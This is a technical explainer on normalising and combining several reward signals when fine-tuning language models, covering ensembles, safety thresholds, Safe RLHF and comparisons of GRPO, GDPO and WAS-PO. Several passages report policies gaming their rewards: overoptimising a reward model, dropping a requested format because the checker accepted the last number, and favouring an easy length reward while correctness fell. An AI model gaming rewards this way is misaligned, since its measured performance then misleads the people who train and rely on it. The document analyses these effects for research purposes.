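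The result depends on the measure of distance. Using the largest single difference instead of the ordinary straight-line distance leads to equal ranges, and adding up absolute differences leads to equal average deviations from the median. The second argument comes from voting theory and is based on the gain, by a theory's own standards, from a slight rise in that theory's probability. Only equal variance makes this gain the same for every theory.

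An example shows why they reject normalising by range. Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If both theories are given the same range, a lie is as bad under the first as ten billion lives of agony are under the second. Even with only 1% credence in the first theory, Sophie then should not lie to a murderer to save her family. Normalising by range gives too much influence to a theory that sorts everything into two categories, because its typical differences are as large as its range. A safety classifier that gives almost every response a score near 0 or 1 would have the same advantage over a smoothly varying helpfulness score.

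Giving rewards equal say divides influence equally between them, but it does not mean that the qualities they measure matter equally. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the objection that some theories have higher stakes, and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. The objection applies to rewards too, since a small spread in safety scores may just mean that the responses are about equally safe. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a researcher who worked with the three on this problem, describes the search for a clearly best normalisation as having in a sense failed.

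They also distinguish narrow normalisation, which equalises variance within each decision, from broad normalisation, which equalises it across all the decisions a person might face. Narrow normalisation corresponds to dividing rewards by a separate spread for each prompt, and broad normalisation to dividing by one spread pooled across prompts. They prefer the broad version because narrow normalisation can lead to cyclic choices (A over B, B over C and C over A) and prevents one decision from mattering more than another under the same theory.

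Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that narrow normalisation can also recommend a plan that is worse than an alternative according to every theory. Suppose someone finds two theories equally likely and expects new evidence to raise one of them to 60%. According to whichever theory gains, option "up" will be worth 5 and "down" 4, while according to the other they will be worth 1 and 4. With only two options, normalisation makes the gap between them the same size under both theories, so the person sides with the likelier theory and goes up. Before the evidence arrives, this plan has an expected value of 0.6·5 + 0.4·1 = 3.4 according to either theory, but always going down is worth 4.

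Something similar can happen with three equally weighted rewards. Each row of the table gives response A's score minus response B's score on one prompt.

| Prompt | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Sum, one scale per reward | Sum, standardised on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

After standardisation on each prompt, every gap becomes 2 or −2, so response A wins two to one every time. But a policy that always gives response A is worse on average under all three rewards.

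The broad version needs a measure of how much each possible decision counts. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the probabilities that a person would assign before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson calls this measure ad hoc and doubts that a person's past probabilities should affect what they ought to do now. He also objects that adding a copy of an existing option can change the variance, and therefore the recommendation. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists "cloning indifference" among the properties to check in a normalisation. Reward scores have the same problem. Scores of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it makes the gap between them 2. Adding eight more copies of the 0 lowers the standard deviation to 0.3, which makes the gap 3.3.

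### The prompt mix changes the weight

Most requests to a chatbot, such as converting units, give it little opportunity to do harm, so safety scores may vary on only a few prompts. Suppose their within-prompt spread is 1 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest. The pooled within-prompt spread is then √(0.1·1²) ≈ 0.32, and dividing the safety scores by it raises their spread to about 3.2 on the prompts where safety matters. If helpfulness has a spread of 1 on every prompt and the two rewards are assigned equal weights, safety counts more than three times as much as helpfulness on those prompts.

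| Share of prompts where safety varies | Pooled spread | Safety spread on those prompts after division |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

If an engineer raises the share of risky prompts from 10% to 40% to make the model safer, and the code remeasures the safety reward's spread, the weight of safety on each risky prompt therefore halves. Safety's total influence over the batch only doubles, although four times as many prompts are risky.

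The trade-off between a helpful answer and a dangerous one should not change because somebody added more arithmetic problems to the training mix. The mix usually reflects which data were available and what else the model has to learn. The extra weight may still seem correct to someone who wants each reward to have equal influence over the whole dataset, since all of the safety reward's influence has to come from a few prompts.

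A simple solution is to measure the spread of the safety reward only on prompts where safety matters, and keep using that number as the divisor when the mix changes. In the example, the divisor is then 1 for any mix. The engineer should choose these prompts by topic, because choosing the prompts with the largest observed spreads would also select those where the reward model is noisiest.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise fixes a reward's scale on a set of audit data. It does this because correcting one bias in a reward also changes the reward's scale, so at a fixed β the policy may change for either reason. Restoring the original scale separates the two effects. Standardising over each training batch doesn't, because the spread of rewards within a batch changes as the policy learns.

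Some recent methods instead apply different rewards to different prompts. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards correct refusals of malicious requests and penalises refusals of harmless ones. It also adds a helpfulness bonus for answers of above-average quality, but only on harmless prompts. The bonus is never negative, so a mediocre but safe answer isn't penalised. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises three rewards separately over each batch, chooses which ones apply to each prompt, and adds a veto against reward hacking. When a reward applies to only some prompts, its spread should be calculated from those prompts alone, or the dilution shown in the table will recur.

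### Combining several models of the same quality

A team may also train an ensemble, which is several reward models for the same quality, in the hope that their errors differ. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* trained each member on its own random resample of the comparisons, normalised each member's scores independently, and averaged the results. Without the normalisation, a member with twice the scale would have twice the weight in the average. Per-prompt offsets are harmless in the average because they shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

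More cautious combinations do depend on offsets. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) includes one method that takes the lowest score from any member and another that subtracts λ times the variance between members from their mean. The table shows the results of both methods for two responses, before and after adding 5 to all of member 2's scores on the prompt, which does not affect comparisons between responses to that prompt.

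| | A, original | B, original | A, after adding 5 | B, after adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Mean | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.75 |
| Minimum | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean − 0.5·variance | −1.63 | 0.22 | 1.5 | −1.03 |

The mean is 0.75 higher for B in both cases. The minimum and the variance-penalised score rank B higher before the change and A higher after it. After the change, member 1 has the lower score for both responses, so the minimum does not reflect member 2's relatively low score for A. The variance penalty now falls mainly on B, although the real disagreement between the two models has not changed.

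The members also need a common scale, and λ has to be chosen for that scale. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so λ = 0.5 behaves like λ = 5. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, avoids the need to adjust λ because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the scores.

An engineer can align the members by subtracting from each one's score its average on a shared set of reference responses to the prompt, then dividing by its within-prompt spread. Eisenstein and colleagues instead used the training penalty described earlier, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They note that models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, have no arbitrary offset, so their scores can be combined without adjustment.

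Coste and colleagues combined the raw scores of five reward models trained with different random seeds. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so their offsets and scales were probably similar. The study treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward and, in the main experiments, deliberately reversed 25% of the training labels. With PPO, taking the minimum score or penalising variance between the scores prevented overoptimisation at β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably reduced final quality. With the smallest reward models, of 7 million parameters, policies trained on the combined scores beat those trained on single models in 50.8% of comparisons for the mean, 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty.

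Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found less difference between the methods of combining an ensemble's rewards. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. How the ensemble members differed mattered more. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed.

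Putting the members of an ensemble on a common scale cannot reveal an error that they all share. When a policy was trained on an ensemble of reward models for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. All the members gave lists high rewards, so a penalty on disagreement would not have helped.

### Thresholds and constraints

A weighted sum always lets enough helpfulness make up for a lack of safety. A safety threshold can prevent this, for example by ranking responses by safety until they are safe enough, then by helpfulness. This requires separate safety and helpfulness scores, such as those from the two reward models trained for *Llama 2* (2023). Its safety model learned mostly from safety comparisons, with about 10% helpfulness data.

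The threshold needs a meaningful zero point, which preference comparisons do not provide. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) evaluated models with a reward model whose scores ran from about −10 to 3. Its cut-offs were chosen after looking at typical scores. Responses to harmful prompts counted as harmless at −3 or above, and responses to ordinary prompts counted as helpful above −2. Both cut-offs would be wrong for a reward model with a different offset, and per-prompt offsets can make a single cut-off too strict on some prompts and too lenient on others. Labelling individual responses as safe or unsafe provides a meaningful zero point, because a model trained to predict the label with σ(c) outputs c = 0 when the predicted probabilities of safe and unsafe are equal.

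Switching between two scores can also reverse the incentive at the threshold. Suppose the reward is the safety score when that score is below 0, and the helpfulness score otherwise. A response with a safety score of −0.1 then gets a reward of −0.1, while a safer response with a safety score of 0.1 and a helpfulness score of −2 gets −2. To prevent this, the designer has to shift the helpfulness scores so that every response above the threshold gets a higher reward than any response below it.

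Safe RLHF, a method introduced by Dai and colleagues, applies the limit to the average instead of to each response. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, one model learns a helpfulness reward r and another a cost c for harm. The policy maximises r, minus the usual KL penalty, subject to

E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ.

In practice, the training reward becomes r − λ·c, and λ rises while the average cost is above the limit τ and falls while it is below, so the engineer no longer has to choose a weight. Multiplying the cost and τ by 10 makes the final λ ten times smaller and leaves the best policy unchanged, so the scale of the cost matters much less than in a fixed sum. Its offset still matters, because adding 1 to every cost has the same effect as lowering τ by 1. A change in the prompt mix can also shift the average cost, even if the policy stays the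 same.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still occasionally produce a disastrous response. With τ = 0, the limit allows one response with a cost of 99 if ninety-nine others each have a cost of −1. Some later methods therefore constrain the distribution of costs or require the limit to hold with high confidence. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets a minimum for each of several secondary rewards, so each needs a meaningful zero point.

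*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because λ changes during training along with the policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. How large the penalty must be still depends on the scale of the reward, since it has to outweigh whatever reward the policy could gain by exceeding the threshold.

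The same applies to a fixed deduction for each unsafe response. *BSO* (2026) writes the reward as r − C·s, where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The best policy divides the odds of an unsafe response by exp(C/β), and approaches the policy that never gives one as C grows without limit. At any finite C, an unsafe response earns the same reward as a safe one if its helpfulness score is higher by C. A deduction of 5 is therefore severe when helpfulness scores have a spread of 0.5 and mild when the spread is 10.

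Constraints can also limit how far each reward rises. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. Each reward has a target, called its proxy point, beyond which a higher score no longer means better quality. In the 2025 study, the researchers found the target for their own reward model by training policies without a KL penalty and comparing the learned reward with a gold model's scores. Constrained PPO adjusts each reward's weight between −1 and 1 to move the reward towards its target, and a negative weight can lower a reward that has exceeded it.

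These targets are raw scores, so after retraining a reward model, the engineer has to convert them to the new model's scale. If the new model also makes different errors, the engineer has to measure again where quality starts to fall.

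## Normalising several rewards before or after adding them

Dividing each reward by a spread measured before training gives every prompt the same divisors. GRPO instead recomputes the mean and standard deviation for each prompt. With several rewards, an implementation can add them and standardise the total, or standardise each reward and then add the results. The order affects how much each reward counts, and the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

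### The two algorithms

Ordinary GRPO adds first. For each prompt x, it takes two steps:

1. Add the rewards r_k with weights: R_i = Σ_k w_k·r_{k,i} for each response i.
2. Standardise R_i over the group, as for a single reward.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed standardising first. Their method, developed at the chip maker NVIDIA, is called group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO):

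1. For each reward separately, compute A_{k,i} = (r_{k,i} − μ_k(x)) / σ_k(x) over the group.
2. Add the results with weights: S_i = Σ_k w_k·A_{k,i}.
3. Standardise S_i over the whole batch.

Each group's values average zero, so the batch step only sets the overall size of the advantages. Without this step, advantages would grow with the number of rewards, and some of the researchers' runs failed to converge. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with a single reward, GDPO's advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number of groups whose rewards are not all equal. If rewards differ within only a quarter of the groups, GDPO's advantages are twice GRPO's.

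The weights have to multiply the standardised rewards. If the code multiplies the raw rewards by their weights and then standardises, the weights cancel.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. One response gets 0 on both rewards, and the other gets 1 on one or both.

| The better response succeeds on | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
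|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO gives both cases the same advantages because dividing by the spread of the total reward removes the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse of the reward signal and show that GDPO can produce many more distinct advantage values.

The number of distinct advantage values is a weak argument for GDPO. Centring the totals without dividing them also separates the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. And if the weights reflect what the designer wants, two responses with the same weighted total are equally good and should get the same advantage. One of the paper's examples is also wrong. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. The two standardised rewards are exact opposites and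 cancel when added with equal weights, so GDPO gives all three responses zero advantage, not the non-zero advantages the paper states.

### How the order changes the weights

The more important difference is in how much each reward counts. If we treat the means and standard deviations as constants, the means act as baselines and drop out of the expected update. For one prompt, the update then follows the gradient of

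GRPO: (1/σ_R(x)) · Σ_k w_k·E[r_k]

GDPO: (1/s) · Σ_k (w_k/σ_k(x))·E[r_k],

where σ_R(x) is the standard deviation of the total within the group and s is the standard deviation used in the batch step.

GRPO divides all the rewards by the same number, so their weights keep the ratio the designer set. GDPO gives reward k a weight of w_k/σ_k(x), which is larger on prompts where that reward barely varies. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, point out that if the designer sets equal weights, the effective weights are also equal under GDPO but proportional to the rewards' spreads under GRPO.

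Suppose correctness and a learned style score both have a weight of 1. On one prompt, each has a standard deviation of 0.5, so GDPO gives both an effective weight of 2. On another prompt, the standard deviation of correctness is the same but that of the style scores is only 0.01, so the effective weight of style rises to 100. A lead of 0.02 in style then makes up for a wrong answer, even if that lead is mostly noise in the reward model.

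As with a single reward, normalisation has a limited effect when rewards are binary (right or wrong). GDPO can change the balance between two such rewards by a factor of at most about 1.2 with 4 responses per prompt, or about 2 with 16.

GDPO partly fixes the problem of small bonuses taking over when every attempt fails. If success has a weight of 1 and a bonus has a weight of 0.1, the 0.1 coefficient still applies after the group step, but the batch step can undo much of its effect. If the bonus varies in every group, independently of success, the advantages in failed groups have a standard deviation of 0.30 when 10% of groups have mixed results, 0.71 when 1% do, and 1 when none do.

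Standardisation is also sensitive to outliers. Bai and colleagues point out that a single extreme score can take most of the advantage in its group, leaving the other responses with almost none. They instead compress large gaps between neighbouring scores and then map the results to a roughly normal distribution.

### GDPO's results

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two rewards. One ranged from −3 to 3 for calling the right tools with the right inputs, and the other was 0 or 1 for following the output format. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

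| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO, centring only | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the smaller model could not follow the format at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The ratio of the two weights can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO has the same ratio and reached 76.3%. Centring alone gives more weight to prompts whose correctness scores vary widely. In a group of four, the standard deviation can reach 3.46 for correctness but only 0.58 for format, so prompts where only the format varies contribute little. The researchers did not rescale the rewards first, so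 the result doesn't show that centring fails when each reward has already been divided by a fixed spread.

For mathematics, the rewards were 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Each model trained for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. The table shows results on AIME, a hard competition.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
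|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both shortened the responses and reduced accuracy, but GDPO reduced it less. On the four easier benchmarks, GDPO was always more accurate for the smallest model, but results for the two larger models were mixed, with most differences below one point. The smallest model's correctness began to fall after about 400 steps of training with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

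The coding experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for solutions that were both short and fully correct. Some runs added a reward for code that ran without errors. The results are simple averages over the paper's four benchmarks.

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Too long | Code with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
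| Two | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Three | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's advantage was in the tests passed. With three, it was in length and errors.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Several groups have since adopted GDPO and tested what happens without it. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to caption images, with continuous rewards for accuracy, coverage and writing quality. When they used GRPO on the summed rewards, the captions scored worse than the untrained model's and were less than half as long as those from GDPO (96 words against 203). A failure this severe suggests that the rewards needed rebalancing, but the researchers did not test whether different weights would have prevented it under GRPO.

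Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, trained a language model that produces several tokens at once, rewarding it for correct answers and for the number of tokens per step. Standardising the two rewards separately improved both accuracy and speed. *Two is better than one* rewards a model's confidence and the agreement between its answers. Separate standardisation kept accuracy near its peak, while accuracy with the summed reward peaked early and then drifted down.

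*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2 percentage points from GDPO on questions about images, but only 0.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model with the best preparatory training. GRPO's rewards fell sharply near the end of most runs. The experiments used one seed. The appendix defines the final normalisation over each group instead of the batch, which would remove the larger advantage GDPO gives when a response succeeds on both rewards.

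The results for GDPO and summed GRPO are closest in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a third method. Its experiments used coding models of four sizes, trained on seven rewards with weights from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. GDPO and summed GRPO performed almost equally at three of the sizes.

| Comparison | Add, then standardise | Standardise, then add |
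|---|---|---|
| *BalCapRL*, caption accuracy and coverage (43.3 before training) | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| *LightningRL*, school mathematics | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, visual mathematics, best preparation | 54.1% | 54.2% |
| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 0.5 billion parameters | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% |
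| *CorrGRPO*, coding, 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% |

*CorrGRPO* includes the weights in its definition of the rewards. If its GDPO runs standardised the weighted rewards, the weights cancelled and formatting counted as much as passing the tests, which would put GDPO at a disadvantage.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so GRPO gives smaller advantages when the rewards rise and fall together, and the reward with the largest spread mostly determines the divisor. The paper's own method, CorrGRPO, keeps the centred total but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. It had the best average at every size, from 28.1% to 51.5%. When only one reward varies, the divisor is 1 and the method is the same as centring alone. This makes it harder to conclude from Liu and colleagues' 0% that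 leaving out the standard deviation is generally a mistake.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports on four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single combined reward that counted secondary rewards only for correct answers. The explanation given in the logs is that the other rewards diluted the correctness signal. However, one variant ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable, so not all of the failures can be attributed to the normalisation.

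### What correlation does to the weights

Rewards often overlap, and their sum then counts the shared part more than once. For example, a response with badly formatted code will usually fail its tests too, and two reward models trained on similar data will often agree.

Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, study this effect and propose a correction, WAS-PO. In one of their experiments, accuracy had a weight of 1, format had a weight of 0.5, and the two had an average correlation of about 0.645 over the batch. The covariance of the sum with each standardised reward is

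accuracy: 1 + 0.5·0.645 ≈ 1.3

format: 0.5 + 1·0.645 ≈ 1.1.

So the sum follows format almost as closely as accuracy, despite the 2:1 weights.

Whether this needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If they represent how much a gain in each reward is worth, a response that improves both is worth the sum of the two gains, and the correlation needs no correction. If two reward models are meant to be independent measures but have largely learned the same thing, adding their rewards counts it twice.

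Olaleye and colleagues instead read the weights as applying to the separate parts of the rewards, and use whitening to remove the overlap. WAS-PO works as follows:

1. Standardise each reward over the whole batch, instead of within each group.
2. Compute the correlation matrix of the rewards and use it to update a running average Σ, with a weight of 1% on the new batch.
3. Multiply each response's vector of standardised rewards by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the rewards uncorrelated if Σ is accurate while keeping each one as close as possible to the original.
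4. Add the whitened rewards with the chosen weights, and standardise the sum over the batch.

### When whitening reverses a reward

Whitening can train a policy to lower a reward that has a positive weight. Suppose two rewards have weights a and b, with a > b > 0, and a correlation of ρ. After whitening, the weights on the original standardised rewards are

v_a = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

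v_b = (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ)).

When the rewards are highly correlated, the difference between them varies little, and whitening magnifies it. That difference counts in favour of the heavier reward and against the lighter one. The weight v_b is negative when (a − b)²·(1 + ρ) > (a + b)²·(1 − ρ), which simplifies to

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²).

| Weights | The lighter reward reverses when ρ is above |
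|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Never |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.20 |

Whitening therefore most easily reverses the effect of a reward with a small weight. Olaleye and colleagues observed this when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The accuracy reward had a weight of 1, and the format reward, given to correct answers that also used a requested phrase or box, had a weight of 0.3. At first, nearly all correct answers used the requested format, and the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98. At that correlation, the whitened weights are 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer without the requested format gets a larger advantage than one with it.

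The average format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.28 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 500. Accuracy still rose from 0.68 to 0.81, because the checker also accepted the last number in a response, so the policy could drop the format without lowering its accuracy. With GDPO, accuracy and format both reached 0.86. The running average made the problem worse. The true correlation had dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but unless new batches showed a negative correlation, the running estimate could not fall below the threshold of 0.55 before step 58. The formula should then have given format a small positive weight again, but by then the policy rarely used the format.

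High correlation does not always cause collapse. In tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, the estimated correlation between the format and length rewards sometimes reached 1.000, yet training continued normally. For responses with positive accuracy, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the policy could not lower it much.

Bai and colleagues had already used whitening with equal weights in May 2026, while training the LongCat-Flash model. Equal weights prevent reversal with two rewards, but it can still occur with three. For example, if one reward has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others, which are uncorrelated with each other, whitening with equal weights gives the first reward a weight of −1.2 and the others 2.1 each.

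Anyone who whitens rewards should log these weights at every step. Olaleye and colleagues suggest setting negative weights to zero or switching off whitening when a reversed reward starts to fall, though they tested neither. They advise against whitening a safety reward unless its weight is guaranteed to stay non-negative. A simpler remedy for near-duplicate rewards is to average them into one and then choose its weight.

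### Training reward and held-out accuracy

Olaleye and colleagues compared all three methods on tool calling, again with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They started with rewards for accuracy and format, then added one for length and another for the structure of the call. Training reward in the table is the weighted total averaged over the run, so it is comparable only within a row. Held-out accuracy is the average accuracy reward on 500 new prompts.

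| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

With three and four rewards, WAS-PO had a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten pairs of runs, but the advantage did not carry over to new prompts. Summed GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO on held-out accuracy with two and four rewards. With three, GDPO did better on average, but GRPO's results varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.076, against 0.012 for GDPO). The held-out figures for four rewards come from only two seeds.

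WAS-PO's higher training reward may have little to do with whitening, because the method also standardises over the batch. If all four responses in a group have positive accuracy, their length scores might have a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation over the batch is about 0.24, because responses with no accuracy get a length reward of zero. GDPO would then give length 24 times the weight that batch standardisation does, and trivial differences in length would determine much of the update. In a test with two rewards and three seeds, batch standardisation without whitening scored 0.965 in training, against 0.972 for WAS-PO and 0.986 for GDPO. Batch standardisation therefore seems to explain why WAS-PO scored below GDPO with two rewards, but the researchers did not run this test with three or four.

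Both this study and Liu and colleagues' used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for tool calling, yet only Liu and colleagues found a consistent advantage for GDPO over GRPO. Several differences could explain this:

- **Reward scales.** Liu and colleagues' correctness reward had a range of 6 and their format reward a range of 1, so summed GRPO gave format little influence. Olaleye and colleagues' accuracy and format rewards both ran from 0 to 1, so there was less imbalance to correct.
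- **Overlap between rewards.** Olaleye and colleagues set every secondary reward to zero when accuracy was zero. If two rewards are positive multiples of each other within a group, both orders give the same advantages apart from the batch step. Liu and colleagues' format reward did not depend on correctness, and their mathematics rewards competed with each other.
- **Batch size.** Liu and colleagues used a batch size of 512 and four responses per prompt, while Olaleye and colleagues used 8 prompts with four responses each. With only 32 responses, the statistics for GDPO's batch step are less reliable.
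- **The test.** Liu and colleagues used the full leaderboard, while Olaleye and colleagues used held-out prompts from the part they trained on and gave partial credit.

Reward scales probably matter most in tool calling, where normalising before adding and normalising after adding differ most in the effective weight they give each reward. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would weight the rewards in summed GRPO to balance their spreads from the start. Unequal scales can't explain GDPO's lead in mathematics, where both rewards were 0 or 1.

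Olaleye and colleagues also warn about a coding error that makes any comparison of GRPO and GDPO meaningless. If a single function returns the weighted sum of all the rewards, the training code receives only one reward, so both methods run on the same total. The array of rewards should have one column for each reward.

### When one reward is much easier to earn

Normalising rewards before or after adding them doesn't stop a policy from learning the easiest reward first. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the smallest model learned to keep its responses short within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness dropped. With equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both receive a total reward of 1.

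Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses went from 2.1% to 2.3% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% with GDPO. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. When every answer to a problem is wrong, length is the only reward that varies, so the policy still learns to give short answers to the problems that need the most reasoning.

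Liu and colleagues therefore made the easy reward conditional on the hard one. In general form, the conditional reward is

r̃_easy = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is a threshold. Here, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model's accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its responses were too long.

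| Who can earn the length reward | Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any response | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Any response | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Correct responses | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Correct responses | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

The condition made the length weight work as intended, so lowering it led to longer responses and, on average, higher accuracy. At a weight of 1, adding the condition raised GDPO's accuracy by 1.6 points, while switching from GRPO to GDPO without the condition raised it by 0.5. However, the condition also weakens control over length, because nothing discourages long responses to problems the model can't solve. With the condition and a weight of 1, 29% of GRPO's responses and 12% of GDPO's on AIME were too long.

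The condition can also be reversed, so that a simple check decides whether a quality score counts. Ye and colleagues counted writing quality only if a caption was between 0.5 and 2 times as long as a reference caption. With limits of 0 and 3, captions shrank to 80 words and the score for accuracy and coverage was 39.4. Raising the lower limit to 0.5 increased that score to 54.0. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* instead adjusts each reward's weight during training according to how far the policy has already mastered that reward.

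As with safety thresholds, a badly placed zero point can reverse the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 plus a learned style score, which is always −3, and a wrong answer earns 0 for both correctness and style. GRPO then trains the policy to give wrong answers. Under GDPO with equal weights, the standardised correctness and style rewards are opposites, so they cancel and the policy learns nothing. Passing the style score through a sigmoid keeps it above zero and prevents both problems.
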